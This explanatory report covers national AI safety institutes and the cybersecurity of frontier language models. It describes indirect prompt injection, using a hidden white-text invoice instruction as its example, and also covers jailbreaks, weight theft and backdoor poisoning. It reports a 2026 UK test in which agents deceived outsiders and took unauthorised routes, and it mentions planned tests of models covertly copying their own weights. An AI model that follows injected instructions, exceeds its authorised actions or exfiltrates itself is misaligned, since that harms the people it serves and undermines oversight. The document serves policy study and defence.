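# The cybersecurity of frontier language models in the work of national AI safety institutes

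## What AI safety institutes are and what securing a language model involves

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models and researches their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and about a dozen governments now have something similar. Most of them made cybersecurity an early priority. Cybersecurity covers several different problems when applied to a language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code.

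*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the institutes' focus to the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley. The governments warned of risks at the "frontier" of AI, from general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, so the frontier models of 2023 no longer qualify.

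### What the institutes do

The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023. Araujo and colleagues group it with the American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three have technical staff, sit inside government and work only on the safety of advanced AI, leaving the rest of AI policy to other departments. None started with regulatory powers, so they needed a company's agreement to examine an unreleased model. Araujo and colleagues think government status probably helps the institutes negotiate this access, because a company that refuses risks stricter rules later. The EU AI Office evaluates general-purpose models much as the institutes do, but it is also a regulator.

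Evaluations are the core of the work. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, which may be much more than it usually does, so evaluators sometimes test a model with its filters off. The simplest kind in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking exercise that the model solves by finding a hidden string of characters. A more demanding kind uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an attack takes many connected steps, for example from one employee's laptop to the main database. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body runs such tests before a model's public release. The results can also be used in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

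The institutes differ greatly in size and role, and the name can refer to a laboratory or a small coordinating office. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues recorded $10 million in funding and around a dozen staff for the American institute. The UK institute (AISI) now reports £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Japan's institute announced at the outset that it would not do its own research and development.

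| Jurisdiction | Founded | Responsible ministry or agency | Name at founding | Later name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| US | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Department of Commerce | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (2026) |
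| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | AI Safety Institute | – |
| EU | Early 2024 | European Commission | European AI Office | – |
| Singapore | May 2024, from a centre set up in 2022 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Digital Trust Centre, as Singapore's AI Safety Institute | – |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | – |
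| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, Ministry of Science and ICT | AI Safety Institute | – |
| France | January 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the Directorate General for Enterprise | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI | – |
| India | January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | IndiaAI Safety Institute | – |
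| Australia | November 2025 (announced) | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Australian AI Safety Institute | – |

The word "safety" has been disappearing from the institutes' names. NIST, the American standards agency, dates the first renaming of its centre to June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented that change as a break with "censorship and regulations". The US centre then shared the acronym CAISI with the Canadian AI Safety Institute for a while. Its current name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch.

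The work has changed less than the names, at least since mid-2025. The list of duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The international network of institutes has also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI (2026) lists ten members, which are the jurisdictions in the table with Kenya in place of India.

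### How a company builds a model and puts it to work

Imagine a company called Larkfield and its model, Lark. Like other language models, Lark is a neural network, made of layers of small processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model is developed. Larkfield first collects and cleans an enormous quantity of text. In pre-training, the model processes this text and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way. In post-training, Larkfield refines the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, and trains it to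 refuse harmful requests. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Nearly everything the training money buys is stored in the model's weights, which are data. If Lark has a trillion weights of two bytes each, the model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any model. Larkfield keeps copies of the weights in storage and loads them into its chips' memory whenever the model runs. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power could run Lark without repeating the training.

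Customers do not normally get a copy. They send requests over the internet to Larkfield's servers, which run the model and return the answers. That makes Lark a closed-weight model. If Larkfield had published the weights, Lark would be an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Publishing the weights benefits researchers and smaller firms, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it, and users can more easily remove its protections and run it where nobody monitors its use.

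The customer also uses more than the model itself. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. Larkfield's system includes a filter that blocks dangerous requests and a team that watches for suspicious accounts. These measures and the refusals trained into Lark are Larkfield's safeguards. A copy of the weights would retain the trained refusals but lack the filter and the team's monitoring.

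Lark becomes an agent when it is given tools and carries out a task over many steps. Suppose a building firm buys access to Lark, connects it to the firm's email and bank account, and instructs it to pay suppliers' invoices as they arrive. Software around the model passes it the goal and the latest email. The model produces a next step, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and this repeats until the task is done. The firm's instructions and the supplier's email reach the model through the same channel, which causes much of the difficulty of securing agents.

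### Three meanings of security

Suppose a criminal opens an ordinary account with Larkfield and gets Lark to help find a way into a hospital's network. The victim is the hospital, while Larkfield's own servers and weights remain secure. The important question is how much Lark added to what the criminal could have done without it. Specialists call this misuse, the deliberate use of a model by a person to cause harm. When the UK institute lists "cyber misuse" among its research areas, it means what a model lets an attacker do to others.

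A different attacker might target Lark itself. An intruder or a disloyal employee could copy the weights out of Larkfield's systems. This is called exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a protected system. The thief then has Lark without the filter or the account monitoring, and can retrain it until it no longer refuses anything. An attacker could also tamper with Lark less conspicuously by slipping poisoned examples into its training data. The resulting model might behave normally until a certain phrase appears, then write code with a security flaw. The US centre's duties include looking for such hidden behaviour, or backdoors, in foreign systems. An attacker can also take some of Lark's value without touching the weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Bengio and colleagues call this distillation, and they report that some researchers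 have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. The new model only imitates Lark, but that may be enough for some buyers.

A fraudster could send the building firm an invoice with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to pay all future bills into a new account. People won't see the instruction, but the agent processes it with the rest of the invoice and may follow it. In agent hijacking, also known as indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions like this in data that an agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker. The fraudster needs neither an account with Larkfield nor access to the model's weights. Protecting against this is part of security in use, which covers attacks on the running model and attacks made through it on other targets.

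These are different jobs, and success at one does little for the others. Perfect security for Lark's weights would not have helped the hospital or the building firm. If Lark were bad at hacking, its weights would still be worth stealing, and it could still pay the wrong account. The organizations that can act also differ. Larkfield controls the security of the weights, the building firm decides how much money the agent may move without a signature, and the hospital has to patch its own network whatever Larkfield does.

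They do overlap, however. If Lark refuses to help the criminal, the criminal may look for a jailbreak, a form of words that gets round the refusal. This is an attack on the model in use, and its purpose is misuse. A thief who wants to hack hospitals may steal the weights just to get rid of the safeguards. If a capable model's weights are published, an attacker can download them and doesn't need to steal anything or defeat a filter.

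### Safety and security

All three cases involve an adversary who wants to cause harm and will adapt to defences. "Security" ordinarily implies such an adversary, while "safety" is broader and covers harm from any cause, including malfunction. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) would limit "safety" to unintended harm so that the two terms cover separate parts of the field, but they acknowledge that others use the broader sense. Bengio and colleagues, for example, include chapters on malicious use in their safety report.

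Lin and colleagues explain the difference with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message. Bob recalculates it from the message he received, and if the two numbers differ, he knows there was an error. This works well against noise but not against an attacker, Eve, who can change the message and attach a new checksum. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Language models have a similar gap. Qi and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that common safety measures reduce accidental harm but remain weak against people who set out to defeat them. A test with well-meaning users can therefore be accurate about safety but misleading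 about security.

The distinction works less well when the model itself behaves like an adversary. Loss of control means harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and beyond their ability to stop it. Under Lin and colleagues' test, this harm is a matter of safety because nobody planned it, but to its victims it can look exactly like an attack.

In August 2026 the UK institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against outside people and organisations. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute attributed this to human decisions. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the research organisation Apollo Research, answered in the same article that the agents had repeatedly chosen routes their operators had not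 authorised, and that similar behaviour by several companies' models suggested a problem that would be hard to fix. Ciaran Martin wrote in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that the most immediate lesson was about monitoring and control during tests. The security technologist Bruce Schneier took a middle position, telling Inside AI Policy in *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the agents had gone well beyond the assignment without breaking any explicit prohibition.

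Both views are partly right. The incident was a safety failure because the testers meant no harm and no outside attacker took part. But the outsiders faced the kind of deception that security teams train for, and two ordinary security measures, tighter network controls and live monitoring, would have limited the damage whatever the cause. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) promised an analysis from both a cybersecurity and an alignment perspective, where alignment means whether a model reliably acts as its operators intend. AISI (2026) followed up on the alignment perspective in October and maintained that a test environment has to prevent harm even when the model inside it misbehaves.

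## How the first research agendas were set, 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Taskforce, the UK institute's forerunner, began in April 2023 as a plan to get AI into wider use. The British government gave it £100 million to build "sovereign" national capability and bring the technology into public services. According to the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, officials expected the first pilots within six months. Nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned cyberattacks, and the plan included safety mostly because businesses and the public would be slow to adopt AI they did not trust.

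By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, which listed "cyber-criminality" first among the examples of misuse it intended to test for. Documents from the preceding seven months record most of the steps that led there.

### Britain's turn to frontier risk

The change began in June, when the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had decided to host a global summit on AI safety later that year. The UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* listed safety research in the run-up to the summit as a key focus. AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

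Hogarth recalled in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that when he arrived, the responsible department employed only one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. The report, dated 7 September, also contains an early official argument for working on cybersecurity. Hogarth wrote that a model approaching human ability at writing software could increase cybersecurity threats, and that a model that became better at modelling biology could increase biological ones. The argument was reasonable, since finding flaws in software draws on much the same skill as writing it, but it rested on an expectation about future models, and Hogarth offered no further reasoning or measurements.

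On the same day the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to a ministerial statement, available in Parallel Parliament's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the name reflected its role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security. Three of the seven members of the first advisory board came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The board also included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The taskforce worked with a private security company, Trail of Bits, on cybersecurity. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, would lead the collaboration at Trail of Bits.

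Before the summit, the UK Government published a fuller assessment of the risks, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which drew partly on intelligence and looked about 18 months ahead. Officials judged digital risks the most likely to appear by 2025 and the most damaging. They expected AI to make existing attacks faster, larger and easier for unskilled people. They thought AI was "unlikely" to fully automate hacking by 2025, meaning a 25 to 35 per cent chance on the government's scale. Terrorists planning a sophisticated physical attack would still depend on physical supply chains, which constrain hackers much less.

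The officials had a reason to put cyber risks first that did not depend on a dramatic forecast. But their "digital risks" also included fraud, impersonation and images of child sexual abuse, so the assessment supported work on online crime in general at least as strongly as work on hacking.

The summit followed on 1 and 2 November. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. The same passage also names disinformation, and elsewhere the signatories affirmed the need to address fairness, bias, privacy and several other matters. The 28 countries and the European Union left out very little, but they ranked some concerns above others.

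The institute's own priorities appeared in the same month, in the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Early evaluations would probably cover four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, which can help criminals as well as legitimate users, with examples from cybercrime to weapons acquisition;
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, manipulation and harm to privacy;
- the safety and security of AI systems themselves;
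- loss of control.

Under system safety and security, the government conceded that existing safeguards could not stop determined people, who could break them or exploit insecure model weights. The founding paper therefore covered both the use of models for hacking and the theft of models. It said the institute would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the taskforce's other work, finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening the country's own capabilities, stayed in the department. Most of the April announcement had been about that work.

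Three months later, Hogarth (2024) wrote in the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that testing for misuse would concentrate on two workstreams: chemical and biological capabilities, and "cyber offense capabilities". Human persuasion and large-scale disinformation, both on the November list of dual-use capabilities, were no longer part of the misuse work. Societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards remained as separate areas. In its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute said that it had set priorities after talking to industry and academia, and that it would test before deployment in the areas where it could add the most value.

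The first published results, in May 2024, covered even less. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth listed tests of cyber abilities, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. Societal impacts, which had its own research director by then, was not included.

### Protecting weights: a menu and a reporting duty

The British government dealt with model theft mainly by asking companies what they were doing about it. Before the summit it encouraged the leading developers to publish their safety policies, and on 27 October 2023 it issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide to what such policies might contain. The fourth of the guide's nine processes is "security controls including securing model weights". Many leading companies had already committed to this process and five of the others in July.

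The guide advises companies to identify their assets, from weights and training data to prompts and test results, and to protect each according to its value. It also advises them to check the security of suppliers, log what users send to a model, prepare for incidents and screen people with access, since a hostile state may find it easier to recruit an employee than to break in. The government gave a reason for security that is specific to AI, which is that a thief may take a model before its developer has added the safeguards. The guide's separate process for reporting vulnerabilities covers attacks on models in use, including jailbreaks and prompt injection.

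Officials called the document a "potential menu" and said they were not mandating any combination of policies. According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, six companies published their policies in time for the summit: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Anthropic had answered under all nine headings in a letter of 5 October, which it published as *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. Readers could compare the companies' answers, but the request gave outsiders no way to check them.

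President Joe Biden went further in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. The order covered "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023), defined as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were trained on broad data and useful in many contexts. They also had to perform at a high level, or be easily modified to do so, on tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

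Companies developing such models, or planning to, would have to report three things to the federal government:

- their training activities, with the measures protecting the training process against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the model weights, with the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers play the part of attackers.

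Until NIST had written guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real events, and self-replication. In the interim, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence.

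The duty was stronger than the British request only in that it was compulsory. Companies had to tell the government how they protected their model weights, but Biden set no minimum standard of protection, so a company with poor security could have complied by describing it accurately.

### The American institute and the end of the order

The order divided the testing work between departments. The Department of Commerce, through NIST, would create guidance and benchmarks for harmful capabilities, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity". The Department of Energy, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, would build tools to evaluate nuclear, biological and chemical threats and threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. NIST had been writing cybersecurity standards for decades, so cybersecurity was a natural subject for an institute placed there, regardless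 of what the summit had decided.

The institute's strategic vision of 21 May 2024 was broad, covering risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). NIST summarised its philosophy in two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Most of the problems listed in it were scientific, such as the lack of standard metrics for frontier AI and immature testing methods.

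Three weeks later the institute's director presented a narrower plan. *U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Kelly, 2024) listed direct testing of frontier models as the first part of the plan, with an "initial focus on capabilities that could pose a threat to national security". The British institute had narrowed its focus in the same way between November and February. Both institutes started with a wide remit, had to decide what a few dozen people would test first, and chose national security.

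President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order by Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden issued it. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty on model weights, but the institute continued within NIST. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump's order of June 2026 gives agencies some similar tasks and treats advanced models as potential dual-use tools under voluntary oversight. Cybersecurity has thus been a reason for federal attention to AI under both presidents.

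### Canada divides the work

Canada launched its institute on 12 November 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes two streams of research. The National Research Council, the federal government's research organisation, would carry out government-directed projects on "priorities like cybersecurity" and projects with other countries' institutes. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds scientists around the world, would pay for applied and investigator-led work.

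CIFAR's stream got 27 million dollars, which left at most 23 million for the government's projects and the office in the ministry. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) gave examples of what the researchers would build on: detecting AI-generated disinformation, adopting AI safely in fields such as health care, and protecting privacy. It described the National Research Council's share as work on government priorities "like cybersecurity and national security".

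CIFAR also started from a different first roadmap, the international scientific report on AI safety chaired by Bengio, which surveys the whole range of risks. A council including researchers and representatives of the three national AI institutes would guide the programme. Ministers could ensure that the stream they directed included cybersecurity research, but in the CIFAR stream it would have to compete with the other topics scientists wanted to study.

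### What the host agencies did to the agenda elsewhere

Japan put its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which also receives reports of software vulnerabilities from the public. The institute had ruled out doing its own research and development, and it started with guides for companies. In September 2024 it published one guide on what to evaluate in an AI system and another on how to attack a system to test it. Araujo and colleagues describe the Japanese approach to standards as light-touch. Companies that build products on other developers' models can use this kind of guidance, so the institute's security work concerned the security of AI systems in use much more than the hacking ability of the newest American models.

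Singapore made an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, its national AI safety institute in May 2024. The centre had received the equivalent of $37 million in 2022, before the Bletchley summit, to work on technologies that help people and companies trust digital services. It kept those interests as the institute. Araujo and colleagues list research as its only activity and found too little information to tell whether the new role had changed its work.

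South Korea set up its AI safety institute within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory under the science ministry. At the launch in November 2024, the safety institute's leaders presented it as a partner that would help Korean AI companies compete abroad by reducing risks, and stressed that it was not a regulator. The original British taskforce had a similar purpose.

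In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues expected a planned French evaluation centre to give innovation more weight than the first institutes had. Three months later, the French government put the new national institute under the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. The secretariat answers to the prime minister and also contains the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. The institute brings ANSSI together with existing computing and measurement laboratories and is not a separate legal entity. Its placement under the secretariat brought security into its agenda. Its tasks include analysing systemic risks to national security, as well as supporting regulation and evaluating the performance of models.

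The EU AI Office took its agenda from the AI Act, which it enforces for general-purpose models. It has a unit for AI safety, and Araujo and colleagues put its setup funding at €46.5 million. The act requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyber threats, which Britain had offered only as one option among several. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, names cyber offence as one of four risks that these developers must always assess.

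The host organisation clearly influenced whether each body wrote guides, did laboratory research or enforced rules. It is less useful for predicting whether a body's agenda included cybersecurity, because a standards agency, a defence secretariat and a market regulator all included it.

### The international network

The institutes began to coordinate almost at once. At the Bletchley summit, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that the British and American institutes would work "in lockstep", according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The two governments signed an agreement on joint testing and research in April 2024. In May, Raimondo presented plans for a global network and a meeting in the San Francisco area, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced. Hogarth hoped that a network would spread the work more efficiently and spare companies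 dealing with each country separately.

The network met for the first time in San Francisco in November 2024. Before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had piloted a joint test on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts, and its performance in several languages. A second exercise, with more members, tested safeguards in ten languages. In the third, in July 2025, members tested agents on cybersecurity for the first time, along with leaks of sensitive information and fraud.

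This order of priorities differs from the one in London or Washington. A joint test has to cover a subject that ten governments can discuss openly, and a country with no classified cyber programme can still contribute a test in its own language. The exercises were also meant more to improve shared methods than to rank models. The name the network took in December 2025, which replaced "safety institutes" with "measurement, evaluation and science", fits that aim well.

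### Two changes of name

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced in Munich on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He made the announcement in a speech at the city's annual national security conference, according to Professional Security's *AI safety report*. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but that a "renewed focus" would protect citizens from people who used AI against the country's institutions and way of life. According to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*, the government said the new name reflected a focus on serious AI risks with security implications.

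Kyle's assurance was only partly accurate. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, so it now covered more of the online crime that officials had warned about in 2023. But the department also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although biased outputs and systemic discrimination had been on the founding list of November 2023. The first published tests, nine months before Kyle's speech, had already left out societal impacts. The new name confirmed a narrowing that was well under way and made it harder to reverse.

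Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a more political reason for renaming the American institute in June 2025, which was to break with "censorship and regulations". He told the renamed centre to concentrate its national security evaluations on demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also asked it to assess foreign AI systems, including possible backdoors, and to resist burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. The new agenda left out individual rights, which had featured in the 2024 vision.

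Kyle and Lutnick gave different reasons for similar changes. Both removed subjects that critics on the right associated with policing speech, and both kept cybersecurity and weapons. Some researchers and campaigners objected to the removals. In Canada, the distinction between safety and security hardly arises in French, which uses *sécurité* for both. The English version of Canada's launch announcement quotes the minister as welcoming a "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security".

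### The British criteria of May 2025

The renamed institute explained how it chose its subjects in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*. It named three considerations among "several factors":

1. The risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security.
2. The most advanced AI capabilities make the risk particularly worse.
3. A government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver the solution.

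Hacking with the help of a model fits all three of the institute's conditions well. An attack on a power grid would be a national security matter, a more capable model could presumably do more damage, and the government knows things about attackers that universities don't. Biased outputs fit the conditions less well. They can cause widespread harm, but they are not confined to the newest models, and academics and civil society groups can study them without secret information. The theft of model weights easily meets the first two conditions, but it is less clear that it meets the third, because the company that holds the weights has to do most of the work to protect them.

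The criteria still leave plenty of room for judgement. The list is open-ended, and it does not set how much less harm would be acceptable in exchange for a greater advantage for government researchers. The criteria also came 20 months after Hogarth gave his reason for working on cybersecurity, so they are better evidence of how the institute justified its programme than of how the programme came about.

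| Date | UK document | Areas named |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First progress report | Cybersecurity, biosecurity |
| October 2023 | Second progress report | Misuse, societal harm, loss of human control, unpredictable progress |
| November 2023 | Founding paper | Dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, system safety and security, loss of control |
| February 2024 | Third progress report | Misuse (chemical and biological, cyber offence), societal impacts, autonomous systems, safeguards |
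| May 2024 | First published test results | Cyber, chemical and biological, safeguards, autonomous systems |
| May 2025 | Research agenda | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, human influence |

The areas for October 2023 come from the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023), in which Hogarth described the demonstrations planned for the summit. The table also shows that the agenda did not shrink at every step, since human influence, which covers manipulation and persuasion, was a separate domain again by May 2025.

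Protecting weights is not among the six domains, but the institute placed it partly under autonomous systems, where the concern was theft by the AI system itself. Researchers had built a test of whether a model could covertly copy weights while carrying out a legitimate task. They also planned to test whether models could attack a developer's infrastructure well enough to steal weights, or covertly add flaws to the developer's code that would make theft easier.

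The institute stated that its work was too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives, and it gave no details about dual-use science. The secrecy is easy to defend, since a detailed list of feared attacks would help an attacker. But it means outsiders can't tell how the institute divides its effort, or whether the public criteria account for the work it keeps secret.

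### Why security came first

Summit politics explain much of the timing. The taskforce turned to safety research in June 2023 with the summit explicitly in view, and Sunak announced the permanent institute a week before the delegates arrived. Because the summit included both the United States and China, it also needed to focus on risks that every government would admit to fearing, and criminals with better hacking tools are easier to agree on than bias or free expression. But the choice of cybersecurity predated the summit. Hogarth had paired it with biology eight weeks before Bletchley, and Biden's order named both two days before. The declaration then helped spread the pairing to other countries. Canada, for example, presented its institute as building on the commitments made at Bletchley.

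The companies had the power to set the institutes' priorities by deciding what to open up, because the institutes depended on their consent. In June 2023 the companies promised access to models, and at Bletchley nine of them agreed to let governments test new models before and after release. Neither promise covered inspections of a company's own networks. An institute could therefore measure how well a model hacks, but had to rely largely on the company's word about how well the company guarded the weights. This is probably the main reason the early British work concentrated on what models could do for attackers. It doesn't explain why hacking came ahead of bias, because anyone who can query a model can test for either. The companies may have influenced that choice through the consultation with industry and academia that preceded the February 2024 agenda, though it is hard to tell how much.

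Ease of measurement may also help explain why the first research agendas included cybersecurity. A capture-the-flag task has a definite result, and a computer can check thousands of attempts. By contrast, the UK Government described some effects of AI on society as "diffuse and hard-to-measure" in its institute's founding paper, and expected to study them partly after deployment, from usage data and incident reports. The results published in May 2024 are consistent with this explanation.

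How easily a risk could be measured seems to have affected which results came out first, but it had much less to do with which risks the governments chose. Both governments ranked biological risks alongside cyber risks from the beginning, even though testers can't let a model help somebody make a pathogen and see whether it works. Cyber tests are also less clear-cut than they look. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that its quick automated tests often fail to capture the most a model can do, which is why it also has experts probe models by hand.

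Security agencies may have reinforced the choice of priorities, but they can't have been necessary for it. In Britain, they were represented on the 2023 advisory board, and the partners listed in 2025 include the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Most of the early research staff, though, came from AI companies, universities and safety organisations, and the American institute chose nearly the same priorities inside a civilian standards agency.

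Canada comes closest to a controlled comparison, because one government founded both research streams at the same time and within the same institute. Cybersecurity was the usual example for the stream that the government directs, while the examples for the researchers' stream were disinformation, health care and privacy. The National Research Council, which runs the government's stream, is not a spy agency, so the difference lies in who chooses the questions. Governments tend to choose risks for which they are already responsible. This explanation also fits the convergence between London and Washington better than the others do.

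The British government claimed in the UK institute's founding paper that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. This is convincing for weapons but less so for hacking, since private companies employ many of the best people in the field and the taskforce itself turned to Trail of Bits in its first months. Such companies usually know less than a government does about who is attacking the country and how. The institute has relied on its security partners for this knowledge. It has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to identify the attacks that would do serious harm, and then tested whether models have the skills to carry them out.

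## The case for measuring what models can do for attackers

On this view, an institute should start by finding out how much a model helps someone attack computer systems. Decisions about filters, customer access and the protection of weights should wait until it is known how dangerous the model would be in the wrong hands. The UK institute has worked roughly this way since 2023 and has published enough about its method for outsiders to judge most of the steps.

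### Reasons to measure first

Governments want to know what a model can do for attackers before a company releases it. The UK Government gave its institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In late 2023, companies ran most tests of the leading models themselves, and outsiders could not verify the results. Without its own tests, a government might learn about a model's new hacking ability only when criminals do.

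However, the warning may be short. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, puts the quickest round of testing at one to two weeks, including the write-up, and the most thorough at several weeks. That leaves time to alert the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and ask the company for stronger safeguards, but not to repair a country's networks. The company may also keep improving the model after the test. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in spring 2026, a newer version of a model AISI had already tested finished a simulated attack that the earlier version could not.

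Supporters also cite the founding paper's argument that such tests need secret knowledge, which a state body can combine with access to unreleased models. A company could get some of this benefit by letting an intelligence agency test its model directly. But an institute can run the same secret tests on several companies' unreleased models, which no company can do with its rivals' models.

Some other protective measures depend on the results of these measurements, though protection against agent hijacking mostly doesn't. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that each of its member companies has published a safety policy that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger further tests or safeguards. Two thresholds are common. A model reaches one if it significantly helps people with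 little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it carries out a whole attack without human help. A company that underestimates its model's abilities would not add the extra safeguards. The forum concedes that nobody has settled what "significant" help means, so even with a good measurement, people could disagree about whether a model has reached the first threshold.

### From a feared attack to a graded task

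The UK institute bases its tests on scenarios it draws up with the NCSC and other government specialists, such as an attack on critical national infrastructure or a large expansion of profitable cybercrime. This keeps the tests focused on threats that people fear, but it can't cover attacks that nobody has imagined.

The institute's staff then work out which abilities a model would need. To attack a hospital, for example, a criminal might have to identify its servers, find a flaw in one, write code that exploits the flaw and move from there to the patient records. The most informative abilities to test are those needed for the steps that currently stop attackers. A criminal who can't find a way into the server gains little from a model that only writes convincing emails. The institute also asks how much expertise a person needs to get dangerous help from the model.

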